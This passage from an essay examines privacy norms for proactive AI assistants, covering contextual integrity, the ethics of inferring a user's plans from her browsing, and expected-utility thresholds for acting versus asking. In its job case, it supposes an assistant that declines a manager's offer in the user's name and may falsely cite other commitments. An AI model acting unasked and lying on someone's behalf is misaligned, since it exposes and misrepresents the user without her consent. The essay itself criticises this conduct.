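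Researchers have begun to study assistants both as go-betweens and as recipients of information. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports on 80 people aged 65 to 80 who talked to a health assistant over three days. They rated from 1 to 7 how comfortable they were with flows of seven kinds of data, including chat histories and voice recordings. In some flows the assistant passed the data on to a clinician or to a relative or other carer. In others it was the recipient and used the data to personalise its help. Including both roles seems right, since the same product can play both within a minute.

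One workable rule, proposed here and not an established norm, is to count as a recipient anyone who can do something with the information. The company is a recipient if it can keep the message or use it for its own ends. The assistant is a recipient if it can carry the message into a later task or pass it on. It is only a tool if neither is true. A program that sorts the inbox and then forgets it would be a tool under this rule, but most assistants released in 2026 would not. Those assistants are in the same position as the secretary and need something like the same terms, including a way for outsiders to know they are there.

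### Finding out what the norms are

Since most of these norms are unwritten, researchers have to ask people about them. They usually use factorial vignettes, very short stories whose details they vary to see how people's ratings change. In her 2025 lecture, Nissenbaum describes a professor who, without a student's consent, tells the department chair about the student's poor attendance. Replacing the chair with the student's parents tests the effect of the recipient, and adding the student's consent tests the effect of the transmission principle.

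In *At the Intersection of Ethics and Technology*, Nissenbaum (2016) describes a study in which she and Kirsten Martin used vignettes to test whether some information is sensitive in itself, as many surveys assume. Each vignette named a type of information, who collected it (such as a doctor, a library or a clothing store), and how it was used. Some uses suited the context, as when a doctor uses health information to treat the patient. Others were commercial, as when the doctor sells it to drug companies for marketing. Participants rated how well each vignette met their privacy expectations.

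Average ratings for health information ran from about −73 to +71, depending on who collected it and why. The type of information stayed the same, so its sensitivity can't explain the difference. The result also supports Datta, because one of the things that varied was how the information was used, which isn't among the five parameters. In another study by the same researchers, on public records, people still cared where information came from even when anybody could look it up.

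According to *Privacy across the boundary* (2026), other researchers, including Apthorpe and colleagues, have used contextual integrity to map which information flows are appropriate in smart homes. Interviews show that people's answers depend on the details. In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), one older woman objected to sending information to her doctor through a voice assistant because she thought the doctor would have to listen to the device. She had no objection to sending the same information in writing. Researchers who asked her only a one-line survey question would have recorded her first answer as a norm. Participants also reconsidered their answers when the interviewer added a condition or a reason.

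*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that fits the theory less well. The researchers showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 vignettes each, in which somebody received the participant's conversations with the chatbot. Of the seven things they varied, the recipient, purpose and topic made no detectable difference. People were about as unhappy with a hospital receiving the data as with an insurance company or a large technology firm. Their ratings did depend on how the data was passed on. On a 100-point scale of appropriateness, failing to tell people about the collection lowered ratings by about 4 points, leaving in identifying details by 2, and failing to anonymise the conversations by a little over 1. Ratings were about the same whether people were told about the collection or asked for permission.

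These effects are small compared with the general disapproval. Even with consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details, the estimated score was only 41. Perhaps people who dislike having their chats passed on at all don't distinguish between unfamiliar recipients. All the recipients were institutions that a chatbot user wouldn't expect to hear from, so the survey doesn't show that people are indifferent to whether their chats go to a sister or a manager.

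Tran and colleagues also asked what people would let a chatbot see in return for more personalized answers. Willingness averaged 63 out of 100 for past chats, 35 for search history, 21 for access to a device and 17 for email. The offer of a $200-a-month subscription raised willingness to share email only to 25. A year later, several companies were selling assistants that depend on such access. Evidently some people have changed their minds, or never acted on what they told surveys. Nearly half of Tran's participants had discussed their health with ChatGPT, although 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive. Attitude surveys can therefore mislead about what people will tolerate, but people's tolerance of a practice is also poor evidence that they think it is right.

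Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the study closest to the illness case, *It's My Agent, Not Me*. They gave 169 people scenarios in which someone passes on private information, and told about half of them that the sender's AI assistant would send the message automatically. Each participant judged the messages as the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about. Each message had nine versions, which varied in how much detail they gave and how much they identified the subject. One scenario concerned a friend who had survived a violent relationship. The least revealing version said that "a friend of mine" was settling into a healthier routine, while the most revealing gave her name, the park where she jogs and the meeting she had attended.

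Having an AI send the message made no significant difference to acceptance overall, but it made people less willing to accept messages that identified someone. Among recipients, acceptance of messages that named another person fell by 13 to 15 percentage points when an AI sent them. Recipients were 14 to 16 points more willing to accept a moderately or very detailed message if it left the person unidentifiable. Identification mattered a great deal whoever sent the message. When the information was about somebody else, the researchers estimated that people would accept about 72% of messages that didn't identify the person, and only 15% to 25% of those that fully did, depending on how much privacy the participant generally wanted.

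These numbers favour the vaguer letter to the manager. But they don't show that people would accept even that letter from an assistant acting unasked, because in every scenario a person had chosen to share the information and the AI only did the writing and sending.

The same study casts some doubt on how far people share norms. Two participants who judged the same scenario from the same position agreed on about 59% of its nine versions on average, compared with about 50% if both had tossed coins. The researchers had chosen scenarios that break accepted norms, so easy cases would have produced more agreement. But an assistant most needs guidance in the hard cases, where the average survey answer may match almost nobody's view. Guo and colleagues conclude that assistants should learn the boundaries of the particular people involved. An assistant can feasibly do this for its user, but doing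 it for her sister would mean studying someone who never signed up.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 30 people judged scenarios about assistants that act unasked. It distinguishes three levels of action: preparing material, suggesting something for review, and carrying it out without confirmation. Participants' trust fell sharply after the assistant chose the wrong level once, even though its work was correct, and returning to the right level didn't necessarily restore it. Thirty people's reactions to scenarios can't establish a norm, and the study examined how far assistants should go, without particular attention to whose information they used. Still, the drop in trust suggests that people judge an assistant's conduct separately from its accuracy, as they do a secretary's.

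### Does the theory favour custom?

Contextual integrity starts from the norms people already have, and critics can reasonably ask why we should defer to them, since many bad practices were once customary. In a workplace where managers expect to hear every employee's medical news, for example, an assistant that passed the news on would be following the norm.

Nissenbaum concedes part of this. In the short essay she calls a breach of custom a warning signal that should make people suspicious of a change but not lead them to reject it automatically. By 2019 she had a fuller defence, which is that old norms usually represent a compromise between many interests, worked out over a long time, and that a new practice should have to be shown to do better. She also anticipates the objection that customs often survive because they suit the powerful. She answers that the evaluation by interests, values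 and purposes applies to old norms as well as new practices, and is as likely as any method to expose a bad one.

That answer is fair but incomplete. The workplace norm would probably fail the evaluation, since employees who have to report their illnesses to a manager may hide them. But Nissenbaum gives no weights for the three considerations, so two careful people could apply them to an assistant that reads family messages and reach opposite conclusions. They can still use the theory to identify what they disagree about.

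Custom can also shift under commercial pressure. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) quotes Google's view that new internet services rapidly change what consumers expect. If enough people let assistants read their family messages, in ten years that will be the custom, and the presumption will favor it. Only the evaluation by purposes could overturn that presumption, so somebody would have to keep evaluating the practice after most people had stopped noticing it.

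### An assistant in every context

The other objection, which is more specific to assistants, is that it is unclear which norms apply to a proactive one. A doctor works in health care and a teacher in education, and their roles determine which norms they should follow. A proactive assistant reads the sister's message, a work chat and a bank statement in the same minute. It seems to be part of every context without having a role in any of them that would determine its norms.

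In the 2015 article, Nissenbaum considers several meanings of "context" in privacy policy, including a technology platform, an industry and a company's business model. She argues that it should mean a social domain, because the other meanings would change little. If a platform counted as a context, the company that built it would largely set the norms. By the same reasoning, an assistant is no more a context than a telephone is. The same telephone carries calls to a doctor, which belong to health care, and calls to a sister, which belong to family life. An assistant that handles the sister's message should follow the family's norms for what it learns there, even when it later helps with the user's work.

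This reply works well for a device that keeps nothing from each call, but an assistant with a memory may put notes from every part of the user's life in one store. Once it has recorded "sister is ill", nothing in the note shows that the information came from a family message. When the user later asks for help with a request for leave, the illness looks relevant. The reply therefore works for such an assistant only if it is designed to record with each note who sent the information, whom it is about and on what terms it was shared, so that it can check those terms before using the note elsewhere. A good secretary likewise remembers whether he heard about the director's operation from the director's wife or from the office.

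Even careful labels leave some cases open. If the sister also worked at the user's company, her message might be both family news and a notice of absence. Nissenbaum's 2010 procedure allows for one context inside another, such as a teaching hospital within health care, but here family and employment overlap without either containing the other. Following the stricter norm seems the better default for an assistant, because it can still pass the news on later if the sister agrees, but it can't undo telling a manager.

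## Does permission to see something include permission to draw conclusions and use them?

In the job case, the user lets her assistant see her browsing, which includes a week of job adverts, and the assistant concludes that she wants to leave her employer. Contextual integrity is a theory about information passing from one party to another. It isn't obvious that any information has passed here, because the assistant already had the adverts with her permission.

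Companies that analyse personal data tend to assume that permission to hold it includes permission to draw conclusions from it. Nissenbaum thinks it doesn't. Philosophers who write about inference are divided, partly because they are thinking of people, who can't always help drawing conclusions.

### The data food chain

Nissenbaum (2019) compares inference to a food chain. People derive higher-order data from lower-order data, as animals higher up the chain feed on those lower down. The terms are relative, so a shopping list is lower-order than the pregnancy someone infers from it but higher-order than the mouse clicks that produced it.

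One of her examples comes from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. At a party, a priest mentions that the first person who confessed to him admitted to a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and mentions having been the first person to confess to him. Neither remark alone reveals the man's crime, but anyone who hears both knows that he is a murderer. American officials combined information in a similar way in the 1980s, when they compared lists of welfare recipients with the federal payroll to find people claiming fraudulently. Later, the department store Target inferred from purchases which of its customers were pregnant.

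Pregnancy is a familiar category, but some higher-order data has no name until somebody invents one. Data brokers, for example, sell a category called "rural everlasting", made up of older, less educated rural people with little money. Nissenbaum sees little difference for privacy between familiar and invented labels, because companies can use either to treat people differently. She adds that machine learning can single people out without any label. If an assistant writes down "user may want to leave her job", the user can at least find the note and delete it, but if it only starts moving recruiters' emails to the top of her inbox, it has used the same conclusion without leaving a note for her to find.

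Nissenbaum identifies three premises in the usual defence of such inferences. The first is that customers hand over data in exchange for a service, so the company is entitled to it. The second is that the company may trade the data like other property. The third is that a company takes nothing more from anybody when it works something out from data it legitimately holds. If these premises hold, the rules for data about vitamin and toiletry purchases also cover the pregnancy that Target inferred from those purchases. Many people feel instead that if a pregnancy is private, a shop should be careful with data about vitamin purchases. The law has been slow to help them, and Oxford Law Blogs (2018) reported that inferences had the least protection of any type of data that data protection law addresses.

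Nissenbaum accepts neither direction as a general rule. Statistics can show that an inference is sound, but not that a particular party should have the result. If the norm is that Facebook learns a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, Facebook's ability to infer it from a list of friends doesn't override that norm. She compares this to fertiliser, which farmers may buy freely but nobody may make into a bomb. Sometimes the danger of the product justifies new limits on the ingredients, as when the American government proposed in 2011 that buyers of large amounts of ammonium nitrate be required to register.

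On this view an inference can be a flow, because somebody ends up with a type of information they did not have before. In the job case, the subject is the user, the information is her plan to resign, and the recipients are the assistant and anyone who can read its notes. The flow is strange because it is hard to say who the sender is. The user shared her browsing without knowing that it revealed her plan, so she had no chance to set terms. The ordinary norm for such plans is still fairly clear. An employee may tell her partner or a friend in confidence, and she decides when her employer finds out.

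### Clicks

Nissenbaum admits that the theory has more trouble with data at the bottom of the chain. Norms apply to things people understand, such as a diagnosis or a salary, but not to the electrical pulses, coordinates and sensor readings that come before them, which she calls data primitives. She compares these to a dent in wet sand. Most people would see a footprint, but a skilled tracker might see that the walker limps, and somebody who had read the news might recognise an escaped prisoner. Similarly, the pulse from a mouse click may turn out to be an order for shoes or a search about syphilis, and the norm about who may know of the search doesn't cover the pulse itself.

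She describes a manufacturer of lighting and heating controls for large buildings. The company could not see how its product affected privacy, since its sensors recorded only temperature, light and motion. But combined with a list of who works in which office, those readings can show where people are. In another case, researchers used smartphone readings to predict whether the phones' owners had an impulse-control disorder.

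A proactive assistant can record a lot of low-level data, such as how long the user stays on a page, how fast she scrolls and what time she stops work. She might share all of this without a thought and still be upset to learn that her assistant had concluded from it that she was bored with her job. Nissenbaum says she has no clear set of recommendations, but she offers some principles. One is that companies should open such inferences to inspection, especially where the norms for the conclusion differ from the norms for the data. Another is that whoever does the computing should bear the burden of proof.

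Consent screens already expect people to understand too much, and Nissenbaum writes that treating consent to the collection of basic data as permission for everything derived from it "makes a mockery of choice". Even a user who understood her own data perfectly could be exposed by patterns learned from other people. If enough job-hunters let a company study their browsing, the company can recognise another job-hunter who has told it nothing. Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum have called this the tyranny of the minority, because the few who disclose something expose everyone who resembles them.

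### Should anyone collect freely and answer only for use?

Regulating who gets data may be pointless if nobody can foresee what it will reveal. Landau (2015) describes growing interest in controlling how people use data instead. Notice makes little sense when companies collect information in countless small amounts, and consent is unrealistic when it requires so many complicated decisions. The legal scholar Freiwald (2013) argues in *Managing the Muddled Mass of Big Data* that once a company has merged data from many sources, rules about how it obtained each piece stop working, so lawmakers should look at what it does with the combined data.

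This approach suits assistants fairly well, because an assistant can't tell which of ten thousand emails contains the receipt until it has looked, and a user who had to approve every look would soon switch it off. OpenAI's dots already partly follow this approach, since the approvals come after the reading.

Nissenbaum (2017), in *Deregulating Collection*, calls the position "big data exceptionalism" and argues that it fits suspiciously well with the business model of the largest companies, relies on ambiguous terms, and doesn't guarantee the public benefits its supporters promise. The fit with the companies' business model is a reason to examine the argument more closely, but it doesn't show that the position is wrong.

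Her better argument is about power. *NYU professor questions big data collection* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2016) describes a lecture in which Nissenbaum discussed Google's Street View vans, which were supposed to photograph streets but were found in 2010 to have also been picking up unencrypted Wi-Fi signals. She argued that simply having the data gives its holder power over people, even if the holder never uses it. Anyone who cares only about use would have to say that nothing had gone wrong yet. Schneier (2016), in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, connects her argument to the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one person dominates another by being able to interfere in the other's affairs, even without doing so.

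Suppose the assistant runs in a workspace that the user's employer manages, and its notes about her include "wants to leave". Even if her manager never asks to see the notes, she has to behave as if that might happen, and she may hesitate to ask for a pay rise.

Supporters of use regulation can reasonably answer that Nissenbaum objects to arbitrary power, and an enforced rule makes power less arbitrary. If the employer couldn't open the notes, or would face a heavy penalty for acting on them, the user would have much less to fear. This answer depends largely on whether anybody can enforce such rules. Nissenbaum doubted it in the lecture, and said that even the European Union seemed to have had little effect on how companies used data. She was speaking two years before the EU's main data protection law took effect. She also rejected the claim that collection is impossible to control, pointing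 out that nobody gives up on policing financial fraud because it is hard to stop.

Drawing a conclusion and keeping it are separate steps between seeing something and using it, and a developer can limit both without stopping the assistant from reading. The assistant can look at the adverts without drawing a conclusion about her career, or draw one for the task at hand without keeping it. These limits leave far fewer conclusions for a rule on use to cover.

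### Can a conclusion wrong someone?

In 2014 the Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in Britain and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. People who signed up got an alert when somebody they followed on Twitter posted something that suggested distress. The charity didn't tell the people whose tweets it was monitoring. It said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. After an angry public reaction, it suspended Radar nine days after the launch and never brought it back.

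Radar worked much like a proactive assistant that only makes suggestions, and the charity meant well. In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, Rumbold and Wilson (2018) use it to argue that an inference can infringe somebody's right to privacy even when it draws on public information. They argue that nobody can waive a right by accident, against the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that people who let others see something give up their privacy over it, even if they do so by accident. In their main example, an actress, Annabel, posts her DNA online to encourage people to donate theirs for research. She doesn't realise that a specialist can tell from it that she has a rare disorder, which she has kept secret. Rumbold and Wilson argue that a researcher who works this out and tells the newspapers violates her right to privacy.

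An example in a footnote to their paper fits assistants even better. Someone going on holiday gives a neighbour a key so that he can water the garden. The key also gets him to the swimming pool, but that doesn't mean he may swim in it. Similarly, a user who connects her browser so that an assistant can find a page she lost also gives the assistant the means to study her career plans, but not obviously permission to do so.

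On their view, you infringe your sister's right to privacy if you notice hints at a family meal and work out that she has lost her job, knowing that she wants to hide it. They accept this awkward consequence but soften it. People have no duty to avoid conclusions they can't help drawing, and the right covers only what there is reason to think the person wanted private. It doesn't cover judgements of character, such as whether the sister is wise. An infringement can also be justified, for example if the family needs to know in order to support her.

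In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) defends the opposite principle, that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, Jones often tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data, learns that owners of that truck nearly always vote Republican, and infers that Jones does too. Jones would rather Tim didn't know how he votes, but Mainz can't see where Tim went wrong. Each step was innocent, so he thinks the result should be too. He also argues that if Rumbold and Wilson were right, and Tim already knew about the correlation and couldn't help applying it, Tim would have to avoid seeing what Jones drove.

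That is a good objection to a rule for neighbours but a weaker one to a rule for software, because developers decide whether an assistant runs the step that turns adverts into a statement about the user's plans. GUM, for instance, produces such statements because its designers wrote a prompt to generate them.

Mainz also makes an exception for deception, which may be broader than it looks. If Tom asks Smith for facts in order to draw a conclusion that Smith wouldn't want him to draw, and Smith doesn't expect this, Tom may have obtained the facts by deception, and then the principle doesn't apply. A company that asks for access to a browser "to help you find things", while planning to infer who is about to change jobs, could well be in Tom's position. Mainz leaves open what makes information legitimately obtained. The example of the neighbour with the key could therefore be used to argue,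 against his starting point, that access for one purpose may not be legitimate access for another. If that argument holds, the two sides would disagree less about assistants than about dinner guests.

A third philosopher, Lauritz Munch, denies that the method matters much. As Mainz reports, Munch sees no relevant difference between looking into someone's belongings with an X-ray device and learning the same thing from statistics. Mainz answers that the X-ray device is an illegitimate way to get the information, while statistics are not. This answer again depends on what counts as legitimate.

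All of this assumes that the assistant's conclusion is true, but assistants are often wrong. If the user was only checking salaries before a pay review, there was no secret to learn. She might still object to the attempt. Munch makes a similar argument in *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, claiming that someone can violate a person's right to privacy without reducing her privacy. He ties the right to being the object of an inquiry, whatever the inquiry finds. Lundgren (2026) argues in *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy* that this explanation fails, and the question remains open.

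Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, go beyond privacy and argue that people can wrong each other simply by what they believe. In their best-known example, a recovering alcoholic comes home with wine on his clothes and his wife concludes that he has started drinking again. He may feel that she owes him an apology even if she says nothing. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* replies that other things may have gone wrong, such as her not hearing his explanation first, but denies that the belief itself wrongs him.

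It is unclear whether any of this applies to software. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggests that it may, and that an algorithm could wrong you merely by predicting that you will commit a crime. But the husband is hurt because of who his wife is to him, and few people have that kind of relationship with a program that has recorded a low-confidence guess about them.

Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, separates this idea from the view that morality can affect whether a belief is justified. On that second view, a belief that would do harm if it were false may need better evidence than a harmless one. This view carries over more easily to AI assistants, because a developer could follow it without deciding whether software has beliefs. The assistant would need more evidence to record "wants to leave her employer" than to record "likes window seats".

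An assistant's conclusions are usually text in a file, which other people may be able to open and which the assistant may use later. That makes them not much like private thoughts, so even someone who thinks a belief alone can never wrong anyone can object to the assistant keeping the file.

### What an action gives away

Even if the assistant is allowed to draw a conclusion and keep it, acting on it can reveal it to others. People can often work out why the assistant acted, even if it doesn't tell them.

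Benthall's dissertation, *Context, Causality, and Information Flow* (2018), defines information flow as causal influence in a context of other causes and people's choices. An event carries information about its cause when the two regularly occur together, as smoke and fire do, so information can flow without anyone sending a message. If an assistant's behaviour depends on what it inferred, information about the inference can reach anyone who sees that behaviour. One system in the dissertation is safe only as long as nobody observes the actuators (the parts that act on the world) on its confidential side.

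In an invented department of 100 people, ten plan to leave. Everyone has an assistant that answers routine requests, and the manager offers everyone a place on a year-long project. The assistants decline for six of the ten who plan to leave and for nine of the other ninety, some of whom are too busy and some of whom the assistants have misread. Before the offer, the manager could say only that any given employee had a 10% chance of leaving. The chance is now 40% for those whose assistants declined, because six of those fifteen people plan to leave.

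The assistants have told the manager nothing about job adverts, and each may have sent the same polite sentence about other commitments. The nine people who declined but are staying come under suspicion too. Accepting also reveals something, because only four of the 85 who accepted, under 5%, plan to leave. If the assistants had declined equally often for those leaving and those staying, the manager would have learned nothing about who plans to leave.

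Benthall models such situations as what he calls data games, which set out what each party can observe and choose. A manager who understood how the assistants behave could invent a long project just to see who declined it. People who handle their own affairs know that this can happen, so an employee who plans to leave may accept the project as cover, or decline it and risk revealing her plan. An assistant that knows only that a long project conflicts with her goal would miss the reason for accepting.

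This definition covers nearly everything a useful assistant does, since nearly all of it depends on something the assistant has learned, but a flow is not in itself a violation. In the illness case, the assistant books a train because of the sister's message, so in Benthall's sense the booking carries some information about her. The railway company can't do much with that information, because people take trains for many reasons. By contrast, the manager who receives the refusal already knows the user, has a stake in the answer, and can compare her with her colleagues.

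An assistant can also use an inference without passing information to anyone else. Suppose it concludes that the user is leaving and stops showing her the company's training courses. No one else learns anything, but she loses opportunities without knowing why. Treating action as disclosure catches some harms that an approval screen would miss, but it can't replace rules about use. This example supports Datta's case for adding use to the five parameters.

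### The job case, step by step

The assistant could first write down what it has inferred. Mainz would see nothing wrong with this if the assistant had legitimate access to her browsing. Rumbold and Wilson would ask whether she had reason to keep her plans from whoever can read the note, and Nissenbaum would ask a similar question about the recipient. If only the user can read it, and she knows that the assistant keeps such notes, it is hard to find a serious objection. But if her employer manages the workspace, the note could expose her plans to the party she most wants to keep them from, so the assistant shouldn't write it.

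Wording also matters. "Looked at job adverts this week" stays close to what the assistant observed and remains true even if she was only checking salaries. "Wants to leave her employer" may be false and could do damage, yet it would be only slightly more useful if she later asked for help with an application.

The second step, drafting a CV, puts the inference to use. The draft shows her what the assistant has concluded, so she can correct it. The risks are mostly practical. A colleague may draw the same conclusion from a file named "CV" in a shared folder, or from a notification that appears while she is sharing her screen. To describe her recent work, the assistant might also take figures from confidential project documents that it can read because she can. Her employer gave her those documents to do her job, and if she sent the CV without noticing the figures, they would reach a competitor.

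Then her manager writes to ask whether she would like to lead a project that runs until the following autumn, and the assistant declines in her name. It has acted on its inference in a reply to the person with the most interest in what it inferred. If the assistant says she has other commitments when she has none, it has also lied for her. A vaguer refusal would avoid the lie but give the manager the same hint. If she wants the project after all, she has to write back and explain the change of mind.

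The assistant could have declined without giving away the browsing if it had a separate reason to decline. If she had told it to turn down all new work until her current project ended, it would have refused whether or not she had looked at an advert, so the refusal would have revealed nothing about her plans. Without such an instruction, it can show her the offer and the date by which her manager needs a reply.

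## How sure must an assistant be before it acts instead of asking?

In the lunch case, a friend has proposed Thursday at one and the user is free. Suppose her assistant estimates an 80% chance that she wants to go. It could accept for her, ask her, or leave the message alone. To choose using decision theory, someone first gives each response two numbers, called utilities, for how good it would be if she wants to go and if she doesn't. The response's expected utility is the average of the two, weighted 80% and 20%, and the assistant picks the response with the highest expected utility. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this method to software that offers help unprompted. Horvitz later co-wrote the GUM paper, and Gumbo uses a version of the same rule.

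### Acting or doing nothing

Horvitz tried the method in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program Outlook. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something or check her calendar. Horvitz had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from what she did. At a high probability, LookOut worked out the date from phrases such as "sometime tomorrow", opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it couldn't identify a day, it opened the calendar to the most likely week. In the middle range it asked whether she wanted help, and at a low probability it did nothing.

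To derive the rule, let p be the probability that the user has the goal. The expected utility of acting is

p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

and the expected utility of doing nothing is

p × u(nothing, goal) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, no goal).

Compared with doing nothing, a right action gains u(act, goal) − u(nothing, goal), and a wrong one loses u(nothing, no goal) − u(act, no goal). Acting is better when p × gain is more than (1 − p) × loss, which rearranges to

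p > loss / (loss + gain).

The value on the right is the threshold probability. If a wrong action loses as much as a right one gains, the threshold is 50%. If it loses nine times as much, the threshold is 90%. The threshold also depends on the user's situation. Horvitz points out that unwanted help is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, and that missing help is worse when she is in a hurry, which lowers it.

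Even when its confidence was highest, LookOut only prepared a draft, in the terms of the ladder of responses, because the user still had to save the appointment. The worst result of a bad guess was an unwanted window on her screen. The rule can be applied to any action, but Horvitz demonstrated it on one that the user could undo in a second. LookOut never became a product, according to Mutlu's university lecture *AI as Design Material*.

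### Asking as a third option

Asking has two utilities of its own, one for each state of the user's wishes. The table gives invented values for the lunch case.

| Response | She wants to go | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Accept for her | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask her | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If the assistant couldn't ask, it should accept when the chance that she wants to go is above 54%, since a wrong acceptance loses 0.7 and a right one gains 0.6. If it can ask, there are two thresholds. Compared with doing nothing, asking loses 0.15 if she doesn't want to go and gains 0.45 if she does, so asking is better above 0.15/0.60, or 25%. Compared with asking, accepting loses 0.55 if she doesn't want to go and gains 0.15 if she does, so accepting is better above 0.55/0.70, or 79%. At 80%, accepting is slightly better than asking.

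With these numbers, asking always scores 0.15 less than the best response to her actual wishes. If a one-tap question on her phone cut that gap to 0.05, the assistant should ask at any confidence from 8% to 93%. Making questions easier to answer therefore raises the confidence an assistant needs before it acts without asking.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison by calculating what an answer is worth. At 60%, the assistant's best choice without asking is to accept, for an expected 0.68. A truthful answer would let it do the right thing either way, for an expected 0.96. The answer is therefore worth 0.28, more than the 0.15 lost by asking. At 95%, the answer is worth only 0.035, because it would hardly ever change what the assistant does. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, this method did at least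 as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

An assistant also has to ask early enough for the answer to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) left information out of the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at different points during the work. On one set of tasks, AI models that learned the missing goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three tries 78% of the time, almost as often as with full instructions. The figure was 50% when they learned it three tenths of the way through, and by seven tenths the information no longer helped. When only a data source was missing, supplying it helped until about halfway through. A proactive assistant hasn't been told the goal, so it should ask before starting any work that depends on the answer.

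### What reversibility changes

Now suppose that the assistant can't take back its reply and that a wrong one would do real damage, perhaps because the "friend" is a former partner whom the user has been avoiding. If a wrong acceptance has a utility of −5 and the other utilities stay the same, accepting beats asking only when the assistant is more than about 97% sure (5.75/5.90) that accepting is right. (Horvitz keeps utilities between 0 and 1, but rescaling them all doesn't change the thresholds.)

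Alternatively, the assistant could put a provisional entry in a calendar that only the user can see. If the entry is worth as much as accepting when she wants to go, and 0.7 when she doesn't, acting becomes the best choice once the probability that she wants to go passes 25%, and asking is never the best choice. Reducing the harm from a mistake lowers the threshold for acting from 97% to 25%, even though the assistant knows no more about what she wants.

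This is why designers sort actions by whether somebody can undo them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that classifies each action by whether it can be reversed and how much damage it would do if wrong. The gate blocks actions on a forbidden list, lets low-risk ones through, and sends the rest to a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests show whether the user could recover from the action, with stronger warnings when recovery is difficult.

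Reversibility can be hard to judge, however. An assistant can usually cancel a train ticket, but the user may not get the money back. It can delete a calendar entry, but a colleague may already have seen the entry and moved a meeting. An assistant cannot take back information once someone has read it, so software that checks only whether it can restore a file or cancel an order will miss much of what matters in the job and illness cases.

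### Gumbo's rule for interrupting

Gumbo applies Horvitz's method to suggestions. For each one, it estimates four quantities:

- p, the probability that the user would find some value in the suggestion;
- B, the benefit of the help;
- C_FP, the cost of a false positive, meaning the disruption from a suggestion she didn't need;
- C_FN, the cost of a false negative, meaning the harm of staying silent when she did need it.

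Interrupting her has an expected utility of pB − (1 − p)C_FP, and staying silent has one of −pC_FN. Interrupting is better when

pB − (1 − p)C_FP > −pC_FN.

Collecting the terms with p on the left gives p(B + C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, and therefore

p > C_FP / (B + C_FP + C_FN).

This is Horvitz's threshold again, with C_FP as the loss and B + C_FN as the gain. A suggestion to look for suit rentals might have a benefit (B) of 7, a disruption penalty (C_FP) of 3 and a penalty for silence (C_FN) of 5. Gumbo should then show it if p is above 3/(3 + 7 + 5), or 20%.

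In practice, too many suggestions passed this test. Shaikh and colleagues explain that the test doesn't account for earlier suggestions, although the tenth in a row is worth less than the first. They added a limit of one suggestion a minute, which still allows 480 in an eight-hour day.

Gumbo uses the formula only to decide whether to interrupt the user. Under a separate policy, it carries out a suggestion itself only if doing so has no irreversible side effects, however high p is.

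That separation is important because the formula would be a poor guide to action. Gumbo's language model rates the benefit of a suggestion, the harm of interrupting and the harm of staying silent from 1 to 10, so the threshold can never be higher than 10/12, or 83%. This is fine for a suggestion that the user can ignore. But if a developer reused the formula for sending messages, the assistant would send one whenever it was 84% sure, even if a mistake would be disastrous. The model may also count the same thing twice. If it rates the benefit of suggesting the suit at 8 because the user needs one for the wedding, and rates the harm of staying silent at 8 for the same reason, the threshold drops from 27% to 16% (with the harm of interrupting rated at 3).

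### When the same model guesses the goal and the costs

Horvitz let LookOut's users set the utilities, or the two thresholds, themselves. Gumbo has its language model estimate everything, so users don't have to fill in a tedious form, but one wrong inference can affect every term. Suppose the model wrongly infers from a week of job adverts that the user wants to leave their job. It will probably also rate help with an application as very beneficial and a missed deadline as harmful. That makes p too high and the threshold too low, and both errors make the assistant more likely to act.

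The thresholds also assume that the probabilities mean what they say, and GUM's confidence scores don't quite. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, show what can follow. PRISM estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that she would accept it, and it offers help when

p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN).

C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, and C_FN is the cost of missed help. When the two costs are equal and the user certainly needs help, PRISM offers it if she is at least 50% likely to accept. With the same costs but only a 25% chance that she needs help, PRISM offers it only if she is at least 80% likely to accept.

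With a small model not trained to give reliable probabilities, this rule had an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.81 for a plain 50% cut-off and 0.47 for a threshold based on the costs alone. After training, the full system reached 0.87. An elaborate threshold can therefore do worse than a simple one if it uses bad probabilities. Fu and colleagues also found that acceptance alone was a poor guide, because people often accept help that comes at a bad moment.

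Another remedy is to give the timing decision to a different model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, trained a small model to decide when to step in and which files or pages the help should concern. It improved the suggestions of all 14 language models they tried, by an average of 16.7 F1 points. Much of that gain came from the better choice of files and pages, as the timing decision alone added about 3 points. The small model learned from examples of when help was appropriate or accepted, so it can't learn from them whether the user would want an assistant to act in her name.

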